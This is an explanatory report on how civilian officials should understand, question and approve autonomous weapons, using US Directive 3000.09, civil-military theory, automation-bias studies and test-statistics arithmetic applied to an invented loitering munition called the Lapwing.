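# Approving autonomous weapons: what civilian leaders need to understand, how the military should brief them, and who should hold the authority

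## The decisions civilian leaders are asked to make

An autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, mainly guns that shoot down incoming missiles in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) expects machine learning and better sensors to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

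In a democracy, a civilian must approve an autonomous weapon at some point between its design and its first use. That civilian may be an appointed defence official, a minister or, occasionally, a head of government. Requests for approval are likely to increase in the United States. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A day later, the Army told its staff to speed up autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (artillery and missiles) for delivery by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

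The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department (now also called the Department of War) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. As of early December 2026, the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

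### Three kinds of weapon

The directive's categories depend on who picks the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, a pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile's own radar guides it through the last part of the flight. Under this definition, software may also find and track candidate targets, rank the targets the operator has chosen, and time the shot, provided a person still chooses the targets.

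An autonomous weapon selects its specific target after it is activated. Israel's Harpy, a drone several decades old, circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for radar signals that match a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on the source. People choose the region and the library, but not the particular radar it attacks.

Human-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons too, but their operators can watch them and halt an engagement. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that protects ships, normally fires under a sailor's direct control. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic mode, and the gun finds, evaluates and shoots at incoming objects on its own. The sailor can still stop the gun but can't realistically evaluate each burst, because the gun works faster than a person could direct it.

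None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Gregory Allen explains why this makes sense in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Harpy's task needs only traditional software, yet it is plainly autonomous. A hypersonic missile might use machine learning to improve its flight path and still fall outside the category, because steering is not target selection. The meaning of "AI" also changes over time; programs that people called AI in the 1990s are now just called software. An approver who asks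 whether a weapon uses AI will learn something about how it might fail, but not whether the weapon or its operator selects the targets.

The boundary is not always clear. A "specific target group" means a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks, not a whole class or model of tank. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The definition does not clearly settle whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. If it does hunt them, the link back to a human choice of target becomes weak.

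Another dispute concerns what counts as the weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, want the directive to cover command software that assigns targets to many drones at once, because the real choice of target may happen there rather than in the drone. Sari separates decision-support software from weapons because the software informs people and applies no force itself. The two positions are closer than they look, since Bondar and Mande are worried about software that does more than inform. Without waiting for a new definition, an approver can ask whether the "operator's selection" in a briefing is a person's judgment or a click on a program's list.

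### An invented munition

This report uses one invented weapon, the Lapwing, as an example to make the later choices easier to follow.

A crew launches the Lapwing from a truck and marks an area on a map. The munition flies there, circles, and searches the ground with a camera. Its software classifies the vehicles in view as military or civilian, and the munition dives on one classified as military. In the first of its two modes, it transmits a picture and waits for an operator to confirm the target. In the second, it attacks based on its own classification, without waiting for confirmation. An operator can call it off in either mode as long as the radio link holds, but its designers added the second mode for battles in which jamming cuts the link.

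In that second mode the Lapwing is an autonomous weapon, because "military vehicles in this area" describes a class of targets rather than a specific group. Under the directive, a weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous. The Lapwing is also not exempt from senior review, the extra approval by top Pentagon officials, because the exemptions mostly cover supervised defensive weapons such as Phalanx, while the Lapwing searches for targets to attack.

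This case is deliberately hard. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz (2025) suggests in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how autonomous weapons could work well without reducing human accountability. Army trucks have many civilian lookalikes, unlike warships and bombers.

### The "human in the loop" that US policy does not require

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack with conventional weapons, though many people, including some generals, believe it requires such a "human in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the text, says the omission was intentional. The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

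Its actual standard is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander who sends a Lapwing in its second mode into a marked area, with good grounds to expect only military vehicles there, might well meet the standard even if no person sees the vehicle that the munition destroys.

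The mistaken belief that policy requires a human in the loop has persisted. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required him to keep a person in the decision cycle. In a correction published by CSIS, Allen pointed out that the directive expressly exempted from senior review the kind of defensive system Pelini was working on. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal force against people. In 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Bloomberg's reporters had just read the military's revised targeting doctrine, under which US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The two statements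 are compatible if the official was describing current practice, which can change without anyone breaking a rule.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end their use.

Horowitz worries mostly that the myth stops the services from building useful weapons, and Pelini's case suggests that this does happen. The opposite mistake looks more dangerous for a civilian approver, who might sign for the Lapwing believing that policy guarantees a human check on every vehicle, when the troops will receive a weapon without that guarantee.

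The real standard is also loose. The US government wrote in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term with no single level that fits every context, and Tan finds no agreed definition of it anywhere. According to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, Britain's rulebook for military AI uses "appropriate human oversight", while wider British policy uses "meaningful human control". The US government has consistently opposed the second phrase because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June 2026 to write the American wording into law. Even if it becomes law, somebody would still have to decide what is appropriate for a particular weapon.

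### Civilian control, and why autonomy strains it

Under civilian control of the military, elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide whether to use force, for what ends and within what limits, while officers advise them and carry out their decisions. Scholars have long disagreed about how far civilians should involve themselves in military detail. In the United States, orders run from the president through the defence secretary to commanders, and Congress has its own powers over the military. For example, the president may create the planned Autonomous Warfare Command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, according to National Law Review. The 2026 presidential memorandum relies heavily on this structure. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*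 that it places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

In an ordinary attack, somebody in that chain considers a particular truck, may notice that it has stopped beside a clinic, and may hold fire or ask a superior. With the Lapwing in its second mode, people make the equivalent choices earlier and in general terms. Engineers pick the training images and set the confidence threshold the software must reach before the munition attacks. Testers pick the test conditions. An official accepts the list of vehicle types, perhaps years before the war, and a commander draws the area on the map. Sari describes target selection as a gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates. On that account, people still do much of the selecting, but the software makes the final choice of a particular vehicle from the category "military vehicles".

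Lawyers disagree about how the duty to verify targets applies when a weapon identifies its target after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that operators must complete the verification before launch. Sari argues that they cannot, because the duty applies to the actual object of attack, which nobody has identified yet.

Horowitz sees less that is new. On this view, a commander who authorises a missile with a smarter seeker is as accountable as one who authorises an AIM-120. The argument is persuasive for a missile fired at bombers over an active war zone but weaker for a munition that waits for whatever drives into view, and Horowitz concedes that ground combat is among the hardest cases. Accountability settles who must answer for a strike afterwards, but civilian control also requires that civilians had a real say beforehand. If the choices that matter are about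 the weapon's software and limits, civilians have to exercise that say while these can still be changed, in meetings that may look purely technical.

### Four decisions that share the word "approval"

The first of those meetings concerns development. In the United States, two under secretaries of defence (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer, must approve a weapon like the Lapwing before formal development. In other countries the decision usually belongs to a minister or a senior procurement official. The directive does not require approval for research, prototypes or experiments, so the Lapwing may already have a flying prototype and supporters when the request arrives. The approvers can still change almost everything about the weapon, and changes cost less at this stage than they will later.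 They can drop the second mode, limit the target list to tanks, or insist that the munition record what its camera saw before each attack.

Fielding means releasing the weapon to the forces for real operations, as distinct from tests and exercises. Even a small batch of prototypes counts if troops will use it operationally. The same offices decide, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research chief. By this stage the airframe and sensor are largely settled, but the approvers can still change the operating limits, meaning the places, times, targets and conditions for which the weapon was tested and approved. They can also disable a mode, demand more testing or training, or refuse. If the department later substantially alters the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment, the weapon needs a new review.

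Approving a weapon for fielding is a separate decision from authorizing its use. Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems to troops faster. It makes legal reviews of weapons due within 10 days after the necessary information arrives. The department said the memorandum did not change the existing rules on operational use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

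Deployment sends a fielded weapon to a particular operation or place. A president or prime minister, or the defence secretary or minister acting for them, normally orders forces abroad, so this is the decision most likely to reach the top of a government. It is also the decision in which a leader can most easily overlook the weapon itself. The directive requires no third approval at this point, so a unit could take the Lapwing among its stores without anyone mentioning it to the leader who sends the unit. A leader who asks can leave it at home, permit only the first mode, or keep it away from towns. But there is no time by then to retrain the classifier, or to get test results for a city when the trials took place in a desert. The Department of Defense requires its regional and functional commanders to use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, so they should refer any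 mismatch back up the chain, provided somebody notices it.

A commander usually decides on employment, the use of the weapon in a particular attack or defence. Political leaders shape that decision through rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how the military may use force. They may reserve the decision on certain attacks for themselves. They may also pre-delegate authority, granting it before a crisis because there will be no time to ask for it during one. The commander can still choose the area, the hour, the number of munitions and the mode, or pick another weapon. Once a Lapwing is circling in its second mode and jamming has cut the link, neither the commander nor anyone more senior can change what it will attack.

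## How much an approver needs to understand

The file that reaches an approver for the Lapwing will contain software documentation, test reports, a legal opinion and a recommendation to approve it. Few under secretaries could check the software themselves, and a minister with half an hour between meetings certainly could not. People have long argued about whether civilians need to understand such details to oversee the military, and some have taken a new position in response to autonomous weapons.

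### Leave technique to the professionals

The political scientist Samuel Huntington made the classic case for civilian restraint in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He treated officers as professionals, like doctors or lawyers, whose special skill is the management of violence. In his model, politicians set the aims and the acceptable risk, and officers choose the methods. Huntington called this "objective civilian control" and thought it kept armed forces both capable and obedient, because officers with secure authority over methods have less reason to enter politics. He argued that civilians who interfere with those methods get worse technical decisions and teach officers to court politicians.

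Huntington's division of labour suits autonomous weapons better than it may seem to. A defence minister might hold the job for two years and deal with pay, shipyards and allies in the same week. Time spent learning how an image classifier works leaves less time for questions that only a politician can settle, such as whether destroying enemy trucks under jamming is worth some chance of hitting a farmer's truck. A definition in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 also fits this division. It says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. Engineers can estimate the level of risk, but they have no special standing to decide whether it is acceptable.

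The attack threshold in the Lapwing's software determines how much risk to civilians is accepted. If engineers lower it, the munition will destroy more enemy vehicles but also more civilian ones. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many civilian vehicles the country will risk for each military one, and that person may well be an engineer trying to meet a performance target. A minister who asks only for "low risk to civilians" unknowingly leaves that decision to whoever sets the threshold.

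Huntington also assumed that the military profession holds the expertise to which civilians defer. In machine learning, companies hold much of that expertise. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the Pentagon division that helps manage education on responsible AI. The division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An approver who defers to officers about a classifier may be deferring to its manufacturer.

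### Question the professionals

Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, attacked Huntington's view in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as war leaders. All four pressed their officers on matters that Huntington would have left to them. Lincoln tried out new rifles himself. Ben-Gurion spent weeks in 1947 interviewing commanders of the Haganah, the main Jewish militia in Palestine, and concluded that it was not ready to fight regular armies. In 1941 Churchill read about an exercise in which five German divisions had supposedly landed on the Norfolk coast, and asked how many ships had carried them and what losses the planners had assumed on the way.

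Cohen calls the relationship between civilian leaders and officers an "unequal dialogue". Both sides speak bluntly and return to the subject repeatedly, and the civilian has the last word. The case for it does not depend on the civilian knowing more than the officers. Churchill had no better figures on shipping than the planners did, but his questions made them state assumptions they had stopped noticing. Asking a good question also takes much less knowledge than answering it. An approver needs no computer science to ask which civilian vehicles appeared in the Lapwing's trials, and might learn that all of them were parked saloon cars. The testers and the programme manager will also sometimes disagree, which leaves the approver with no single professional judgment to defer to.

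One weakness is that Cohen chose four famous successes. A less gifted minister might waste the officers' time or mistake a fluent answer for a sound one. The usual counterexample is Lyndon Johnson, who went over lists of bombing targets in Vietnam and still lost the war. Cohen replies that Johnson fussed over targets but didn't press the generals on whether their strategy could work. That is fair, but it implies that civilians should probe the right details, and Cohen's four cases give little help in identifying those beforehand. This is especially a problem for an approver who may meet the Lapwing's team only twice, whereas Churchill could return to a subject every day for five years.

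### Refuse what nobody can predict

Huntington and Cohen both assume that someone involved in the decision knows what the weapon will do, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from the possibility that no one does. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC urged states to prohibit those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its main reason is that the law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to limit the harm they expect to cause, and a person who cannot foresee an attack's effects cannot do either.

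*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, adds that if a weapon does something its commander could not have foreseen, a court may find nobody guilty. Criminal law generally holds commanders responsible for harm that they intended, or that they knew about and failed to prevent. A longer briefing for the minister would not solve either problem, because nobody has the missing knowledge.

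The Lapwing's mistakes depend on what drives past. A farm lorry loaded with pipes may look like a rocket launcher, and if the testers never tried pipes, the error rate from the trials is a poor guide to a district full of irrigation works. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that every weapon is somewhat unpredictable. Gunners cannot say where each shell will land, but they do know the pattern in which shells scatter, and that pattern stays the same whoever is standing in the field.

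Whether a weapon is predictable can therefore depend on where forces use it. The ICRC's wording allows for this, since it covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed. The same Lapwing might be predictable enough over a stretch of front that civilians left months ago, but not over a market town. For autonomous weapons outside the prohibition, the ICRC wants limits on targets, duration and area, and wants forces to use them only where civilians are absent. An approver can write such limits into an approval.

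"Explain" is the hardest of the ICRC's three verbs to satisfy. Engineers often cannot say why a neural network, the usual kind of image-recognition software, gave a particular truck a high score. If the ICRC's standard requires that kind of explanation, it rules out nearly all weapons that recognise targets this way. On a looser reading, it requires only an explanation of which conditions cause mistakes and roughly why, for instance because mud hides a vehicle's markings. A serious test programme can often provide this, and an approver who cannot get it has good grounds to refuse.

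Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, not just limits on where and when they are used. The ban would probably cover the Lapwing's second mode. Governments that reject the ban still have to address the narrower point, which seems right. If the engineers, testers and officers cannot say what the weapon will do in the conditions where troops will use it, it does not matter how well the minister understands the file.

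### A working standard

A workable test borrows from all three positions. No official document contains it in this form, but an approver probably understands a weapon well enough to decide on it if they can answer six questions in plain words, without turning to an officer for help:

1. What does the weapon do without human help?
2. Where must nobody use it?
3. How does it fail?
4. Who can stop it, and how fast?
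5. What else could do the job?
6. What evidence would reverse the decision?

For the Lapwing's second mode, a good answer to the first question might be that once the crew has marked an area and launched, the munition looks for a vehicle that its software classes as military and dives on it, and nobody sees that vehicle beforehand. To say this, the approver needs to know the last point at which a person acts, the list of vehicle types, the largest area a crew may mark and how long the munition can circle. They also need to know what happens when it finds nothing. A Lapwing low on fuel might drop harmlessly into a field, explode there, or attack a vehicle with a lower score than it would have accepted half an hour earlier. Each of these is a design choice, and the last would alarm most ministers if they knew about it.

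The places to avoid depend largely on the pictures the software learned from. An approver needs to know whether these included snow, dusk, narrow streets and the civilian vehicles of the country where the forces expect to fight. The approver can ignore the number of pictures, because even a million pictures of dry open country would do little to prepare the software for any of these. Civilian vehicles can resemble military ones, since armies sell old trucks to farmers and builders, and some ambulances share a chassis with military vehicles.

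An approver should understand failure broadly, as the Department of Defense does. Besides ordinary breakdowns, it counts jamming, decoys, coding errors, enemy hacking and confusion between operator and machine as causes. For the Lapwing, an approver should know which mistakes are likely in which conditions and which ones an enemy could provoke on purpose, for example by parking military trucks among civilian ones or painting them like delivery vans. Interpreting the error rates takes some statistics, but an approver can understand without any that Lapwings will tend to make the same mistakes. They all run the same software, so a load of pipes that fools one will probably fool the others on the same day, whereas fifty human gunners would make different mistakes.

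The promise that an operator can call the Lapwing off is true but misleading, because the operator can't do so under jamming, which is when the second mode is meant to be used. The approver should also ask how many munitions one operator watches and how many seconds pass between the start of the dive and the impact. If the answers are twelve munitions and eight seconds, the operator will stop very few mistakes even with a good link. After a bad strike, somebody must be able to order every unit to stop using the second mode, and the approver should know who that is and how long the order takes to reach a truck crew under jamming.

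An approver can easily neglect the alternatives because the file is about the Lapwing. The services could buy it with the first mode only. They could use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which both sides in Ukraine have flown because jammers cannot cut the connection. Or they could keep using their current methods, perhaps shelling the road, which could kill more civilians than the Lapwing would. Refusing a weapon can also cause harm, including to the troops who go without it. The approver therefore needs estimates of the harm and military effect of each realistic alternative in the same conditions, preferably from people who don't work for the programme.

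An approver should decide what would change their mind before saying yes, when that is easier to do. For the Lapwing, it might be a single attack on a civilian vehicle inside the operating limits, or a trial in which cheap paint fools the software. Somebody then has to collect the evidence. The Lapwing destroys itself along with any recording on board, and it cannot send back its last pictures under jamming, so the forces would need another drone or a patrol to find out what it hit. Ministers cannot assume that a plan for this exists. KJZZ reported that the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and other tools, and that officials on three of them did not know whether anybody would monitor their projects continuously after deployment.

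As a rough rule, an approver needs to know a technical fact if a different value would change the answer to one of these questions. The attack threshold clearly qualifies, and so does the age of the map that marks hospitals, if the weapon uses one. The number of layers in the neural network, the programming language and the maker of the processor don't. A fact's relevance can also change. The software's version number is unimportant until the contractor ships an update, after which the approver needs it to check whether the trials tested the weapon that the troops will receive.

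If the approver can't answer a question about the weapon but an officer can, and can show the evidence, the approver needs another half hour of briefing. A good briefer will then check that the approver has understood by asking them to explain the answer in plain words. If nobody can answer the question, there is a gap in the weapon's development, and the approver can order more tests, restrict the weapon to conditions where the answers are known, or refuse approval. Confusing the two situations could lead a confident minister to approve a weapon that nobody understands, or a nervous one to reject a well-tested weapon because the briefing was poor.

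### What the rules require of approvers

American rules are much clearer about what the users of an autonomous weapon must understand than about what the officials who approve it must understand. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the military services to train operators and commanders, and to review that training periodically, so that they understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Before a weapon is fielded, senior reviewers must verify that this training exists. The department lists the findings these reviewers must make about the weapon, but sets no similar standard for what they must know to make them.

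Two general phrases in the directive relate indirectly to how much an approver needs to understand. People who authorise the use of an autonomous weapon must do so "with appropriate care", and "relevant personnel" must have an "appropriate understanding" of AI technology and how it was developed. The Department of Defense does not say whether an under secretary counts as relevant personnel. The requirement for appropriate care applies to authorising use, which is a separate step from approving a weapon for fielding. A lawyer could interpret either phrase broadly enough to cover approvers, but it would be hard to show that an approver had failed to meet the requirement.

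The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an international document that the United States launched in 2023, comes closer. Under it, states should train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" and can make judgments that fit the context. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). A minister who sends the Lapwing abroad, or permits its second mode there, plainly approves its use. An official who releases it to the forces arguably does too. But the declaration does not define "sufficiently", and its guidelines are not legally binding, as the Lieber Institute at West Point notes in a commentary with the same title as the declaration.

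In the newest American measure, section 5(c) of the June 2026 presidential memorandum, the White House gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum is to train "relevant personnel" to use AI systems according to the rules and to keep up with what the most advanced AI can and cannot do. The memorandum again leaves "relevant personnel" undefined, so the phrase may or may not include approving officials. The requirement also sits in a section on building capacity for adoption, and its wording suits users of AI more than people who must decide whether a particular weapon is fit to use. Such a course could teach an approver useful vocabulary, but it would not answer any of the six questions about the Lapwing.

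### Does knowing more about AI help?

One can reasonably hope that officials who know more about AI will trust it about as much as it deserves. Horowitz and the security researcher Lauren Kahn have done much of the relevant research.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw an identification supposedly made by a teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI, using quiz questions, experience with software and general familiarity. Their statistical model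 estimated that people with the lowest scores switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as beginners' overconfidence, and it suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people defer to it more. But the evidence is weaker than the sample size implies. Switching was sometimes the right choice, because the advice was randomly right in some rounds and wrong in others. Few people were at the well-informed end of the curve. Three quarters of the scores were below about 0.31, the highest was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,000 people got both quiz questions right.

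A later study by Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, which people could get right by looking carefully, the survey group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 18 and 8 per cent after adjusting for other differences. Both groups rejected correct advice in roughly 45 per cent of trials.

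The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but a person's AI background had no detectable effect on the error rate once the researchers accounted for membership of the West Point group. The gap may instead be due to the cadets' military training, their attention to the task (they were much better in the practice rounds) or the three years between the two surveys. The researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

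The researchers told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still going through them. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials after the first description and 4.6 per cent after the second. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of sound judgment, since a tested system normally deserves more trust. But the experiment randomised the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the adviser described as extensively tested was right no more often than the other, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. A minister who reads that the Lapwing has undergone extensive testing similarly cannot tell how much to trust it without asking what the tests covered.

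Neither experiment closely resembles a minister's decision. Horowitz and Kahn note that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior military staff, not White House officials. Ministers have days or weeks to decide instead of seconds, they hear from people whose careers may depend on the answer, and they judge a whole weapon rather than one picture. The studies give modest reasons to doubt that a short general course on AI prepares someone to approve weapons, and to ask what words like "tested" are based on. They cannot show how often a well-informed minister would decide wrongly.

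Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed a representative sample of 690 local officials in the United States, who decide on such things as police software and driverless cars. Officials who said they were familiar with AI tended to approve of more uses for it, including military surveillance. The survey is useful here because its respondents make real public decisions, but it recorded only what they favoured, with no correct answers to mark them against, so it can't show whether familiarity improves judgment. The link could also run the other way, because people who already like AI may read more about it.

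Knowing more about AI may not make people more supportive of autonomous weapons. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Those who knew more about AI were more supportive of autonomous cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Across the six uses together, the best predictor of support was whether a person thought AI in general was beneficial. Ministers get briefings that the public does not, and may be less swayed by their general impressions of AI. But a good or bad experience with a chatbot is no evidence about the Lapwing, and an approver would do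 well to notice if it is influencing their judgement.

*No Substitute for Experience* (2017), by the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders, is the research closest to a minister's job, although it is not about AI. It examines whether experienced advisers can make up for a president's inexperience in foreign policy. Saunders compared the decisions to go to war with Iraq in 1991 and 2003. George H. W. Bush had been vice president, CIA director and an ambassador, while George W. Bush had been governor of Texas. Several senior advisers, including Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and Paul Wolfowitz, served both men. Saunders argues that the elder Bush could monitor these advisers and probe their plans, and that advisers prepare more carefully when they expect such scrutiny. Under the younger Bush, the same people had more freedom and faced fewer hard questions. Their experience did not make up for his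 inexperience, and may have made their mistakes harder to catch.

Two presidents are a small sample, and their wars differed in other ways. The later war followed the attacks of September 2001 and aimed to overthrow a government, which is much harder than driving an army out of Kuwait. Saunders also studied foreign policy experience, which does not guarantee skill with test reports. Still, the mechanism should apply to defence ministers, because approving a weapon mostly involves overseeing expert subordinates. Peter Feaver's theory of delegation also makes monitoring central to civilian control. The relevant experience is probably having questioned earlier weapons programmes and seen which promises were met. Most ministers will lack it when they first have to decide on an autonomous weapon. They can hire somebody who has it, but if Saunders is right, that person cannot do all of the checking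 for them.

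## Reading the test results

Suppose the army wants 2,000 Lapwings, and the test report opens with two encouraging results. In 300 flights over a desert range, using the mode that attacks without confirmation, no Lapwing hit a civilian vehicle. In a separate trial on recorded pictures, the software recognised 95 per cent of the military vehicles and mistook only 1 per cent of the civilian ones for military. With simple arithmetic, an approver can see that even if both results are true, the Lapwing could still hit more civilian vehicles than military ones in the district where the army plans to use it.

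### What 300 clean flights show

A weapon that rarely makes mistakes can, by luck, make none in a short trial. The approver therefore needs to know how high the Lapwing's error rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of a trial without mistakes.

If the munition makes a wrong engagement in a fraction *p* of its flights, the chance that any one flight goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* flights in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 flights, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So a Lapwing that hits the wrong vehicle once in 100 flights would still complete all 300 without an error about one time in 20. Statisticians conventionally use one in 20 as the threshold, so they call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate. For any long run of clean trials, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

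At the upper limit of 1 per cent, 2,000 munitions would produce 20 wrong engagements. The true number might be zero, but a briefer who reports "no errors in testing" has not ruled out 20. An approver who would accept only two in 2,000 needs an upper limit of one in 1,000, which takes 3,000 clean flights, more than the number of Lapwings the army plans to buy. Testers can fly some munitions repeatedly with dummy warheads and fill much of the gap with simulation, but then somebody has to show that the software misidentifies simulated lorries about as often as real ones. One wrong engagement in 300 flights would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

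The calculation works only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Suppose the testers set up 30 scenes and flew each ten times. If the munition does the same thing whenever it meets the same scene, the 300 flights count as only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent, or 200 wrong engagements in 2,000. The number of different scenes is therefore usually more informative than the number of flights. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise says that repeating identical conditions shows how much a system varies, but not how it behaves across all the situations it could meet.

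### When almost every vehicle is civilian

The 1 per cent in the picture trial is the share of civilian vehicles that the software misidentifies. An approver cares more about the share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles, which depends on how many civilian vehicles the software encounters.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under the Lapwings' cameras and 2 per cent of them, or 200, are military. The software recognises 95 per cent of those, or 190. It also mistakes 1 per cent of the 9,800 civilian vehicles, or 98, for military ones. If the munitions attack everything the software classes as military, they make 288 attacks, of which 98, or 34 per cent, are wrong. If only 0.2 per cent of the vehicles are military, the same error rates lead to 19 correct attacks and about 100 wrong ones, so 84 per cent are wrong.

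| Military share of vehicles seen | Military vehicles in 10,000 | Correct attacks (95% of military) | Wrong attacks (1% of civilian) | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7,500 | 7,125 | 25 | 0.35% |
| 2% | 200 | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 19 | about 100 | 84% |

The row for 75 per cent could describe the desert range, where the testers put out mostly military vehicles because they wanted to see the munition hit them. Only about one attack in 290 would be wrong there, and about one time in three, 300 attacks in a row would be free of mistakes. The same software can therefore produce both the test flights without a mistake and the alarming figures lower in the table.

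Three machine-learning terms help in reading such results: recall, precision and accuracy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells programmes to include all three in their test strategies. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, which is 95 per cent in every row. Precision is the share of its "military" verdicts that are right, which falls from 66 per cent to 16 per cent between the lower two rows. Accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are right. It is the least useful of the three here, because a briefer who calls a weapon "99 per cent accurate" tells the approver almost nothing about whom it will hit. The Lapwing's accuracy is 98.9 per cent when 2 per cent of vehicles are military and 99.0 per cent when 0.2 per cent are, although in the second case most of its attacks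 hit civilians.

Engineers can improve precision by raising the attack threshold. Suppose a stricter setting cuts detection to 70 per cent and false alarms to 0.1 per cent. If 2 per cent of traffic is military, the Lapwings would then make 140 correct attacks and about 10 wrong ones. The wrong share would fall from 34 per cent to 6.5 per cent, but the Lapwings would miss 50 more military vehicles. Getting the wrong share down to 1 per cent at the original detection rate would require software that mistakes only about one civilian vehicle in 5,000 for a military one. Demonstrating that would mean testing the software on roughly 15,000 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

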